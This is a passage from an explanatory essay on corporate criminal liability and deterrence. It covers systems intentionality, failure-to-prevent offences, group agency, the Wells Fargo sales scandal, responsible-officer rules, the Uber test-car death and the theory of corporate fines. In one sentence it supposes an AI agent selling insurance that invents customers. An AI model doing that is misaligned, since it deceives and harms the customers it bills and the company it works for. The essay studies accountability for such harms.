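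To apply this to a company, a court would first work out what system the company actually ran, whatever its official policies said. Running a system is deliberate, so the company intends the conduct that the system coordinates. The court can also infer that the company knows the system's main features, since otherwise the steps would fit together only by luck. To decide separately whether the company intended a particular result, such as billing people who never agreed, the court would look at the default settings, the missing checks and the company's response to complaints. A company that claims the result was a mistake would have to prove it.

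The main test of the idea so far is the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which offered vocational courses paid for by government loans to students. Hales's *'Game-changer' ruling to target dodgy business tactics* reports that the college hired marketers who used gifts such as free laptops to tempt people to enrol. When the recruiters complained about the college's procedures for screening out people who could not manage the courses, the college abandoned those procedures. They had reduced the risk that unwitting or unsuitable people would enrol, or would still be enrolled when the college could claim their fees. The college claimed and kept about A$54 million for such students, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*.

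The High Court held that the college had acted unconscionably. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, and found that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally without first looking for an individual whose state of mind could be attributed to it. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting this reasoning and describes Justice Edelman's separate judgment as a related approach. On that count, four of the seven judges would have adopted Gordon's reasoning or something close to it, although Bant herself says only that Steward and Beech-Jones arguably endorsed it. The case concerned a civil penalty under consumer law, so it is a precedent for finding a company's state of mind in its systems, but not yet for convicting a company of a crime on that basis.

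Edelman and Bant also disagree about which systems belong to a company. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of the senior people who control the company. Bant worries that this would let a company disown practices that developed through training and bonuses while its executives paid no attention. If the insurer's programmer added the ten-minute rule without telling anyone, Edelman's version might not cover it, but Bant would probably say that the insurer adopted the rule by continuing to use it.

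Bant's broader version creates its own risk that a court will mistake carelessness for purpose. In *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, she says the college's only aim in removing the safeguards was to raise profits by enrolling unwitting and unsuitable students. But the college might have wanted to keep its recruiters happy and not cared who enrolled. That would still be reckless, but some crimes require intention, and for those the difference could decide the case.

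The method suits automated systems. Bant argues that when an algorithm causes harm, there is often little point in searching for the person at fault, and that the company's choices show in how it set up the algorithm. Bant has applied the method to Robodebt, an automated scheme through which the Australian government wrongly demanded repayment of welfare benefits.

### Failing to prevent fraud

British law also has offences that don't require proof of a corporate state of mind. The Bribery Act 2010 made it a crime for a company to fail to prevent bribery, and section 199 of the 2023 Act, in force since September 2025, does the same for fraud. The prosecution must prove that an employee, agent or other associate of a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 employees,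 turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million.

The organisation is then guilty, and faces an unlimited fine, even if none of its managers knew about the fraud. It can avoid liability by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. Slabe notes that this puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence.

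If a clerk forges signatures and the insurer bills the customers, a trial under section 199 would largely concern how the insurer manages its clerks. Government guidance tells companies to consider whether bonuses and commissions give staff a motive for fraud, so an insurer that had never examined its quota would be in a weak position. Section 199 therefore addresses the incentives behind the offence much more directly than respondeat superior does. Unlike section 199, section 250 requires a guilty senior manager and allows no defence based on good procedures.

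It applies only if someone commits fraud, which requires dishonesty. Under the ten-minute rule nobody is dishonest, so the insurer has not failed to prevent any fraud. An AI agent that invented customers would raise the same problem.

### Whether a group can have a mind of its own

Some philosophers argue that a company can literally have intentions. In 1979 Peter French based this claim on a corporation's "internal decision structure". The structure includes an organisation chart, which fixes who decides what, and rules, including the company's basic policies, for recognising when a decision is the company's. French imagined executives of Gulf Oil voting to join a uranium cartel. Each might have a private reason for their vote, even a bribe. But if they followed the company's procedure, and joining served its established policy of making a profit, the company had its own reason for joining.

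Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), describe groups that reach judgements none of their members holds. This is a better answer to the objection that a company's reasons are just some people's reasons written into a policy. Suppose three people on the insurer's risk committee consider whether the quota will lead to undetected forgery. They agree that it will if and only if three things are true.

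| | Honest clerks cannot meet the quota | Clerks who fall short will forge | Auditors will miss the forgeries | The quota will lead to undetected forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on every column, it contradicts itself, because it accepts all three premises and rejects what follows from them. It can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and drawing the conclusion from the results. It then officially judges that the quota will lead to undetected forgery, although Anna, Ben and Carla all believe that it will not. List and Pettit proved that no voting method can guarantee consistent judgements for every possible set of members' opinions if it treats all members equally and handles every proposition in the same way. A group that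 has to stay consistent must therefore sometimes depart from what most of its members think.

If the committee records its conclusion and doesn't change the quota, the insurer seems to have knowingly taken a risk, even though each member can sincerely deny knowing of it.

*Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* rejects all such theories. It argues that criminal guilt requires free will, and that a company's will is never free because it cannot be contrary to that of the people who make it up. An individualist could add that any blame belongs to Anna, Ben and Carla, who chose how to vote, read the minutes and did nothing.

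This is persuasive about a committee of three who can all read the minutes, but less so when hundreds of people each contribute a little, or when the people who designed the procedure have left. The paper says that the vast majority of the Californian utility's employees, including both of its chief executives, did not choose to leave unrepaired the particular wires that started the fire. An individualist may have to accept that a company can cause many deaths without anyone being guilty of a crime.

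Whether a company has a mind matters less for deterrence than for retribution. A fine changes the incentives of whoever sets the insurer's quota, even if the insurer has no mind. But a criminal conviction also blames the defendant, which is harder to justify if the company is only a name for the people in it.

### Replacing everyone but keeping the quota

Suppose the insurer replaces all its employees on 1 January, from the clerks to the chief executive, but keeps the quota, the software and the bonus plan. It remains guilty of any crimes it committed last year, because it is the same legal person. The rules differ over whether it is guilty of what happens under the new staff. In one case, a new clerk forges signatures to meet the quota. In the other, nobody forges anything, but the insurer keeps billing people who never agreed, because of the ten-minute rule, and none of the new employees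 realises it.

| Rule | A new clerk forges signatures | The software bills people and nobody realises |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Collective knowledge | Guilty through the clerk alone | Guilty only if the new staff know enough between them and the company is flagrantly indifferent |
| Senior manager test | Not guilty unless a senior manager is also guilty | Not guilty |
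| Australian corporate culture | Guilty if the culture encouraged or tolerated forgery | Possibly guilty, if the culture led to the false bills |
| Systems intentionality, if criminal courts adopt it | Guilty if forgery is part of how the system works in practice | Probably guilty if the company keeps the rule despite complaints |
| Failure to prevent fraud | Guilty unless the company's procedures were reasonable | Not guilty |

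The insurer is guilty of the new forgery under respondeat superior, but its guilt doesn't depend on the quota. It would also be guilty if it had abolished the quota and the clerk had forged signatures for some other reason connected with her work.

When employees leave, a company loses some of its collective knowledge. A new complaints officer has to find out that customers were denying their purchases, even though the previous one knew. Written records preserve some of what the company knew, and in the Bank of New England case the evidence included an internal memo and a branch manual. But if the new employees never read the records, the prosecution would have to rely on the company's indifference.

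Replacing people clears the company most completely under the senior manager test. The new directors can truthfully say they knew nothing about the forgeries, and a company that changed its directors often enough could keep making that claim for years.

Systems intentionality gives the opposite result, because it makes the employees' thoughts largely irrelevant. The insurer's response to complaints would then matter a great deal. French argued in 1984 that a company that learns it has caused harm and does not change its ways can be held responsible for that harm as if it had intended it. An insurer that dismisses every clerk but keeps the quota has not changed what led to the forgeries.

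In the reverse case, the insurer keeps its employees but scraps the quota, rewrites the software and pays fixed salaries. The law still treats it as the same offender. In *Successor Identity* (2019), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis criticises the American rule that a company formed by a merger inherits the criminal liability of the companies that merged, however much has changed. He would instead make guilt depend on whether the company's character has survived, in particular whatever disposed it to offend. By that standard, the insurer remains the same offender if it replaces its staff but keeps the quota, though it may eventually become a different one if it changes the incentives, even with the same staff.

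This makes sense if the aim is to stop the company from offending again, since a reformed company has less to correct. But it could badly weaken deterrence if reform wiped out the penalty for past offences. The firm in the earlier example could earn $10 million a year from its practice until the authorities caught it, then reform and keep the money. A court could prevent that by fining the company for the old offence anyway, and considering the reforms only when deciding whether the company needs supervision.

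## Punishing individuals inside organisations

However a court judges the insurer as a company, people in it set the quota and forged the signatures. One argument for punishing them is that managers must serve their own prison sentences, whereas a company can pay a fine with its shareholders' money. Disgrace is also personal, because a convicted manager has to explain the conviction to every later employer. And since a company acts only through people's decisions, penalising the person who makes a decision influences it directly.

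*Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* argues that only individuals should be punished. It compares a $10,000 fine on a person worth $1 million with a $1 million fine on a company worth $100 million. Each fine takes 1% of the defendant's wealth. The person bears all of the first fine, but a manager who causes the company to break the law is affected by the second only through her own shares and any discipline the company imposes. Managers may even have the company plead guilty to keep themselves out of jail.

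The Californian utility that pleaded guilty to manslaughter received a criminal fine of $3.5 million, on top of almost $2 billion in civil fines and about $13.5 billion for fire victims. Between 2019 and 2023 it added $15.1 billion of wildfire-related costs to its customers' bills. Three months after the plea, its equipment started another fire, which killed four people.

But a utility cannot repair its whole network in three months, so the later fire shows little about whether the penalties deterred anyone. The company could pass on its costs because it is a monopoly whose regulator sets its prices, whereas an insurer with competitors would lose customers if it tried the same. Shareholders who knew nothing of the neglect still profited from it, and a fine takes back some of that profit.

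The comparison of the two fines also leaves out what the firm earns from the crime. In the earlier example, the firm earned enough from the practice to offer an employee more than any fine the employee could pay. Prison is a stronger deterrent in such cases, because few well-paid managers would accept years in prison for any bonus the firm could offer. But it deters only people who think a court might convict them.

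Choosing whom to convict is the harder problem. The paper discusses a trucking company whose sick-leave policy led dispatchers to send out drivers who were ill. It favours prosecuting the people who made the policy and sparing the drivers, which also follows from the argument from replaceability. But if directors choose not to monitor their employees, and an employee then commits a crime that the directors did not command, the paper favours punishing only the employee. By that reasoning, a manager who sets an impossible quota and never mentions forgery might well escape punishment, while the clerk who commits forgery to meet the quota is convicted. Where nobody willed the harm, the paper would leave the matter to civil claims.

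### Dismissals at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, relied for more than a decade on punishing its clerks. It gave branch employees targets for selling accounts, cards and other products. According to the Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, thousands of them responded with fraud and other misconduct. They forged signatures, opened accounts customers had not asked for, and moved customers' money into those accounts to make them look used.

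KQED reported that Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between 1 January 2011 and 7 March 2016. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors produced with an outside law firm, gives enough dates to compare the dismissals with what happened to the sales goals.

| Date | Employees who left over sales misconduct | Sales goals and senior managers |
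|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 21 in the year | Goals in force |
| 2004 | 223 in the year (projected) | An internal investigator recommends cutting or dropping the goals |
| April–June 2007 | 61 in the quarter | Carrie Tolstedt becomes head of the branch business this year, and goals keep rising |
| October–December 2013 | 447 in the quarter | Goals slightly lower for 2013, and the press exposes the misconduct |
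| January–March 2016 | 162 in the quarter | Goals lower again but still in force |
| July 2016 | No figure | The bank replaces Tolstedt |
| October 2016 | No figure | The goals end, and the chief executive, John Stumpf, resigns |
| February 2017 | No figure | The board dismisses four more senior managers |

Between 2007 and 2013, the number of people leaving each quarter over sales misconduct rose sevenfold, or about fourfold relative to the size of the workforce. That could mean only that the bank was catching more of them. But the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a token sum also fell, from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, which suggests that more people were getting accounts they did not want. The dismissals may have slowed the growth of the problem, but they did not stop it.

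One reason is that bankers who didn't cheat also risked losing their jobs, because the bank threatened those who missed their goals. The investigator wrote in 2004 that employees cheated because they were afraid of this. Bonuses seem to have mattered less. In early 2012, a banker who made 13 qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $800 a quarter, and employees the bank caught cheating seldom mentioned the money.

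Staff turnover was also so high that many employees must never have met a colleague who was fired for cheating. It was at least 30% every year from 2011 to 2015, and it reached 41% in 2012. According to one witness, Tolstedt believed there were always people willing to work in the branches. When Stumpf learned in 2013 that the bank was firing about 1% of its branch-business employees each year for sales misconduct, he concluded that the other 99% were doing their jobs correctly.

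The misconduct began to decline after late 2013. By early 2016, quarterly departures had fallen by almost two-thirds, and customers were putting money into more than 95% of new accounts. The bank had been dismissing people all along, so dismissals alone do not explain the decline well. The *Los Angeles Times* had also exposed the practice, and the bank was monitoring sales more closely and had begun to lower its sales goals, although most branches still could not reach them. The published figures do not show how much each of these contributed.

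They also stop six months before the bank abolished the goals, so they don't show what that change achieved. The nearest thing to evidence on that comes from the investigator, who reported in 2004 that two other banks had revised their sales incentives and then dismissed significantly fewer people for this kind of cheating. The investigator suggested that Wells Fargo do the same, but the bank's task force left the suggestion out of its memo to Tolstedt later that year.

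### Reaching the people who set the goals

A bank can replace its head of branches as well as its tellers, but only the head of branches can change what everyone else has to do. Wells Fargo's dismissals stopped well below that level. Between 2011 and 2015, only nine people above branch manager lost their jobs after investigations of sales misconduct, and the most senior of them was two levels above branch manager. The law firm read 1,341 of the investigation files and found only nine in which an employee accused a district manager of explicitly directing misconduct. Accusations against branch managers were much more common, so some of the managers the bank dismissed had done more than give in to pressure.

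Regional managers had some power over conditions in their branches but none over the bank's overall goals. Shelley Freeman, who ran the Los Angeles branches until 2009, ranked her staff by sales and pushed them hard to sell more. While she was there, the share of new accounts that customers put money into was lower in Los Angeles than in the bank as a whole. After she left for Florida, the Los Angeles share was consistently higher than the bank's. In Florida the share had dropped to about 71% by September 2012, when the bank's was about 77%. This is some evidence against the argument from replaceability, because a new manager appears to have raised the share in Los Angeles while head office kept the same goals. But under her successor, Los Angeles also became the centre of the practice of moving customers' money to make new accounts look used.

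On 8 September 2016, about two months after replacing Tolstedt, the bank agreed to settlements with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney that cost it $190 million. Five days later it announced that it would end the sales goals. This decision followed the appointment of a new manager, a public scandal and a penalty on the bank, but no regulator or court had yet punished a senior manager. Individual penalties therefore cannot have caused the change, although fear of them might have contributed.

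The penalties on senior managers came years later, and several were later reduced. Tolstedt was the only executive to face criminal charges. Her crime was obstructing a bank examination, not causing the false accounts, according to the Justice Department's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty*. She also accepted a $17 million civil penalty and a ban from banking. Prosecutors asked for 12 months in prison, according to Morrow's *Former Wells Fargo executive avoids prison time*. American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo scandal* reports that the judge gave her three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and said that prosecutors had singled her out.

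The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, brought civil cases against eleven executives. Eight, including Stumpf and Tolstedt, paid a total of about $43 million, according to the OCC (2025). In January 2025 the agency ordered two former auditors to pay a total of $8.5 million and the branch business's former risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, to pay $10 million. All three appealed. The auditors settled in April for a total of $150,000. Russ Anderson settled in November without paying anything, and the agency dropped her ban from banking, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. The bank's insurance had paid for all three's lawyers, who probably cost many tens of millions of dollars. Chris McNeil, the retired judge who heard their cases, said that the auditors' fines would probably seem "laughable" to the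 branch employees who lost their jobs.

The bank took far more from its senior managers than the regulator did. By April 2017 its board had cancelled or reclaimed more than $180 million of their pay. The bank later withheld roughly $34 million from Timothy Sloan, who succeeded Stumpf and left in 2019. Sloan sued, and a Californian court sided with the bank, according to Law360's *Wells Fargo Beats Ex-CEO's $34M Back-Pay Lawsuit*. This supports the economists' idea that a company under enough pressure will discipline its own people. The pressure on Wells Fargo lasted for years. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing until it managed its risks better, and lifted the limit only in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025). In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

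### Financial advisers who find another job

Someone dismissed from one company can still work elsewhere in the trade. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, measures how much this matters by following every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. Advisers have a public disciplinary record, so the researchers could see who had committed misconduct, such as selling unsuitable investments or trading without permission, and where they worked next.

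About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, so firms do punish it. But 44% of those who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year. The firms that hired them tended to have more misconduct among their existing advisers and to pay less. Misconduct was also more common in firms that served ordinary households, and in counties with many elderly people and low levels of education. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who are unlikely to check an adviser's record, while other firms compete on a clean reputation.

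These results support only part of the argument from replaceability. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. If that reflects their character, they are not interchangeable with their colleagues, and barring them from the industry would prevent some harm. If it reflects the firms that hire them, their replacements would behave the same way. Both are probably true to some extent, since people with a record and firms that tolerate misconduct seek each other out. Either way, when a firm dismisses an adviser and another hires him despite his record, the risk moves from the first firm's customers to the second's.

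### Officers who had the power to prevent it

The responsible corporate officer rule lets American courts convict senior officers without proof of what they knew. It comes from cases about food and medicines. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a company that bought drugs and sold them under its own label had shipped some that were mislabelled or below strength. The jury could not agree about the company, but it convicted the general manager, Joseph Dotterweich, who had played no personal part in the shipments. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four.

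*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule in a much larger organisation, Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to its president, John Park, and found more when they returned two months later. Park said that he had relied on subordinates to deal with the problem. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse him if his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he failed to do so. Slabe notes that an officer has a defence if he can show that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

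This duty belongs to the post, so if Acme had replaced Park, its next president would have had the same duty and the same power to clean the warehouse. An officer also gains nothing by arranging not to hear bad news. At Wells Fargo, where Tolstedt tightly controlled information about sales misconduct, a rule like this would have made her superiors' ignorance a much weaker excuse.

But Park's fine was only $250. Penalties can be larger. In 2007 three executives of Purdue, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug, as did an affiliated company. The executives paid $34.5 million between them and received probation and community service. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to further crimes, committed between 2007 and 2017. Its owners had not changed, and it still earned most of its money from opioids. Because both the company and its executives were punished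 in 2007, it is impossible to tell which sanction failed, but removing three leading managers plainly did not remove the incentive to break the law.

### Senior managers in British finance

After the financial crisis of 2008, few senior British bankers faced any personal penalty, partly because regulators could not establish who had been responsible for what. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry, assigns responsibility in advance. Every senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of the areas they answer for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager if it can prove that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but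 dropped the idea before the regime began.

Firms must also certify each year that less senior employees in jobs that could do serious harm are fit for them. Before hiring for such a job, a firm must obtain references covering the past six years. The references address the problem Egan and colleagues found in America, although a firm that wants an adviser with a bad record can still hire him.

Evidence on whether the regime prevents misconduct is limited. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and a survey of opinion does not measure misconduct. Comparing misconduct over time would not settle the question either, because banks were paying very large fines in the same years, which could also have changed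 behaviour.

Regulators have rarely used their powers over senior managers. One exception involved TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018 and locked many of them out. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, and the next year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB properly checked whether its supplier was ready. The supplier was partly responsible for the system's failure, but Abarca's job was to decide whether TSB could rely on that supplier. An executive who approves an AI agent based on its developer's assurances would be in much the same position.

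### The driver in the Uber test car

Clear responsibilities help only if they match what people can control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure may fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over how the system behaved. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

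The death of Elaine Herzberg is a good test of the idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked up too late.

America's National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and something else, and each time it discarded the path it had been tracking. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before the car responded to an emergency, and it had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while the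 computer was driving. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Similarly, the only person prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX crashes was a Boeing pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

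In the prosecutors' defence, Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and she was able to do it. Uber's rules banned phones, she spent about a third of the trip looking down, and the police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. The Safety Board itself named her distraction as the probable cause. She only had to look up and brake, whereas the pilots and plant operators in Elish's main examples faced confusing instruments in a sudden emergency. A driver who causes a death while watching television in an ordinary car can expect to be prosecuted, and having a computer drive does not obviously make this conduct more excusable.

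The reply justifies convicting Vasquez, but it doesn't justify charging only her. The Safety Board also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, particularly its weak supervision of drivers. People who monitor a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, yet Uber seldom checked its video recordings of drivers. Replacing Vasquez with another driver working alone at night on a familiar route would have left that risk in place. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car and left the emergency braking on, changes that only the company could have made.

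A company that deploys an AI agent could put a clerk in the same position. Suppose the insurer has her approve every policy its agent sells, and the agent sells 4,000 a day. In an eight-hour shift, she has about seven seconds for each one. If she approves a policy for an invented customer, she has failed in a duty she accepted, and a court might reasonably say so. But whoever decided that one clerk could check 4,000 policies a day made the failure almost certain, and will soon need another clerk to replace her.

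## Punishing the organisation itself

A clerk who has seven seconds to check each policy cannot lower the quota, but the insurer can. If the insurer is fined, its shareholders lose money and should press the board, which should in turn press the executives to lower the quota, pay for more checks or discipline whoever broke the law. A company should be good at this because it already supervises its staff and can dismiss people on evidence that would not satisfy a criminal court.

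*No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) is the classic account of how this chain breaks. The title comes from a remark attributed to Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century judge, that a company has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". John Coffee, an American law professor, wanted to keep punishing companies, but he thought cash fines worked as a kind of tax on misconduct and deterred very little of it.

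### From the fine to the manager

The chain starts only if the law holds the company responsible. Tests limited to the board or senior managers can therefore weaken deterrence, as ProMarket notes.

Even when a court convicts, the fine may be too small for shareholders to notice. In the American electrical equipment price-fixing cases of 1961, the average company fine was $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, which was less than 0.3% of its net profit for the year.

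Judges and regulators hold back from large fines partly because they also hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as workers laid off when a company is short of money. Economists reply that a fine is a sunk cost, so a factory worth running before the fine is still worth running afterwards. Coffee answers that companies tolerate marginal operations in good years and cut them in a crisis, and that a convicted company may struggle to borrow. In one case he describes, several infants had strangled in cribs made by a company with annual sales of $281 million. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission could have sought $1 million but accepted $175,000, apparently because most commissioners feared that a larger fine would interfere with the company's campaign to warn parents.

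A large loss to the company may still not worry its directors much. Fairfax (2011), in *On the Sufficiency of Corporate Regulation*, argues that American company law has essentially stopped using personal liability for directors and officers to influence what companies do. A director who never asked about the sales quota might lose a seat on the board, but would seldom lose any savings. Shareholders can sell, though, and a falling share price hurts executives who own shares, so the loss still puts some pressure on them.

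Coffee thought most corporate crime began among middle managers. Head office typically sets each division a profit target and leaves the methods to the manager. Suppose a crime carries a 40% risk of detection, which is too high to attract the company. A manager who has a 50% chance of dismissal for missing the target may commit it anyway, because the company's conviction affects him only indirectly. In one case, a chemical plant dumped mercury into the Niagara River, apparently because its manager feared the company would close the ageing plant if it had to meet the legal standard, a fear that a larger fine on the company would not have reduced.

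Coffee also wrote that very large firms see middle managers as a "fungible commodity", easy to sacrifice and replace. He therefore wanted the law to punish both the company and the individual. If it punished only individuals, senior executives could express shock at each offender and keep demanding the same results from their replacements.

### The deterrence trap

Even if a company responded to every dollar of expected cost, a fine would deter it only if the fine exceeded the gain divided by the chance of punishment, and the company might not have that much money. Coffee calls this the deterrence trap. In his example, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime that the authorities have an 8% chance of detecting. The fine would have to exceed $12.5 million. Even if a court took everything the company owned, the expected loss would be only $0.8 million, which is less than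 the gain from the crime.

The firm in the earlier example, which only a fine above $50 million would deter, could be in the same position. If the whole firm is worth $40 million, its expected loss is at most $8 million a year, so the practice remains profitable.

The size of the problem depends on how often companies get caught, which nobody knows. Coffee argues that most corporate crimes are easy to hide, because people who buy an unsafe product may never learn what harmed them. Price-fixing is easier to discover, since it requires several companies to keep the same secret. His detection rates are illustrations, and he concedes that there is not even a rough estimate of how much white-collar crime occurs.

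The evidence on what companies can pay is better. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) cites a finding that 35.7% of organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they had done. Even more could not have paid a fine that allows for undetected offences, because it has to be larger than the harm. But most of these organisations were small businesses. More than 95% of the firms convicted between 1984 and 1988 were closely held, meaning that a few people owned them and usually ran them too.

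A multinational bank is unlikely to run out of money, but the law may limit its fine. American federal law generally caps a company's criminal fine at twice its gain or twice the victims' loss, unless a fixed statutory amount is higher. If a company is fined a maximum of twice its gain and must also hand the gain back, it pays three times what it made. That deters the company only if the chance of punishment is above one in three, although damages and lost customers can add to its losses.

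Coffee's own remedy was the equity fine, which a company pays in new shares. To take half of a company worth $100 million, a court would order it to double its shares and give the new ones to a fund for crime victims. The company would keep its cash, so its workers and customers would be better protected, and the penalty could be much larger than the money in its accounts. Executives would lose money on their shares and options, and the fund's large holding could help someone take over the company and replace them. The objection is that shareholders would bear the whole cost, including people who bought their shares after the offence. An equity fine also cannot take more than the company is worth, so it reduces the deterrence trap without removing it.

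### Companies with too little to lose

The same ceiling affects accidents. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on safety.

Whether people with limited assets take care depends partly on the liability rule. Suppose an accident would cause $100,000 of harm, and $2,000 worth of care would cut its probability from 10% to 5%. The care is worthwhile, because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, someone with $30,000 reduces their own expected loss by only $1,500 if they take care, so they don't. Under a negligence rule, a careful person owes nothing, so taking care removes the entire 10% chance of losing $30,000.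 That reduces their expected loss by $3,000, so they take care. Shavell proves that a negligence rule keeps people careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does, although people with very little will be careless under either.

Insurance could help, but people with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would otherwise never bear. The law can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are and to weaken it when they cannot. Either requirement can also shut out small firms whose work is worth the risk.

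A rich company can make part of itself judgment-proof on purpose. The owners of a company, including a parent company, normally risk only what they have invested in it. Suppose an insurer worth $500 million moves its telephone sales into a subsidiary with assets of $1 million. A $50 million fine on the subsidiary would collect only $1 million, so at a 20% risk of detection the expected penalty is $200,000, the same as the employee faced in the earlier example. The subsidiary has become a component that the insurer can let fail and then replace. A court may be able to hold the insurer liable if its own staff took part or if it ignored the subsidiary's separate existence, but such cases are exceptions. AI agents might make such subsidiaries even cheaper to run.

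Pollution data suggest that subsidiaries take less care when their parent companies are protected from liability. Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied American industrial plants after a 1998 Supreme Court decision made it harder to make parent companies pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9% relative to other plants. The subsidiaries seem to have invested less in pollution control, since their production did not grow enough to explain the increase.

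### Why a company may choose not to look

Large fines can also discourage a company from investigating itself. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, such as better locks on a warehouse of painkillers, from policing measures, which increase the chance of discovering an offence. Recording brokers' calls at a securities firm is a policing measure. The recordings deter some fraud, which saves the firm money. But they also give prosecutors evidence of any fraud that still happens, and under strict liability the firm has to pay for that fraud.

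In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees commit offences if the firm does not monitor them, and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If it monitors its employees, only three of them offend, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring prevents two offences but adds half a fine to what the firm expects to pay, so raising the fine discourages monitoring further.

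If checking the recordings would only add to the firm's liability, employees have good reason to doubt that anyone will check them.

Arlen and Kraakman propose keeping the firm liable for every offence but charging it much less if it monitors its staff, investigates suspicions and reports what it finds. Each penalty equals the harm divided by the relevant probability of detection. If an offence does $1 million of harm, a firm that has done all three pays $2 million for each detected offence, and a firm that has not pays $5 million.

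| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of detecting each | 20% | 50% |
| Expected penalties with a flat $2 million fine | $2 million | $3 million |
| Expected penalties with Arlen and Kraakman's two fines | $5 million | $3 million |

With two levels of fine, the firm will monitor its staff if monitoring costs less than $2 million, which is the harm the two prevented offences would have caused.

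The lower fine, which the insurer pays even if it monitors well, matters as much as the higher one. A court can check whether the insurer recorded its sales calls, but it would struggle to decide whether a quota of forty policies a month was too high. If good monitoring removed all liability, the insurer could record every call and keep a quota that tempts its clerks to forge. The lower fine for each forgery gives it a reason to reconsider the quota without a judge having to set one.

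Reporting is harder to encourage than monitoring. Once the firm has found an offence, it can report it and pay a certain fine of $2 million, or stay silent and risk a fine of $5 million. It gains by reporting only if the authorities have more than a 40% chance of discovering the offence anyway. If that chance is 20%, the higher fine has to exceed $10 million, and a firm that cannot pay that much is back in the deterrence trap. For such firms, Arlen and Kraakman suggest the government could inspect monitoring programmes and penalise bad ones before it has found any offence.

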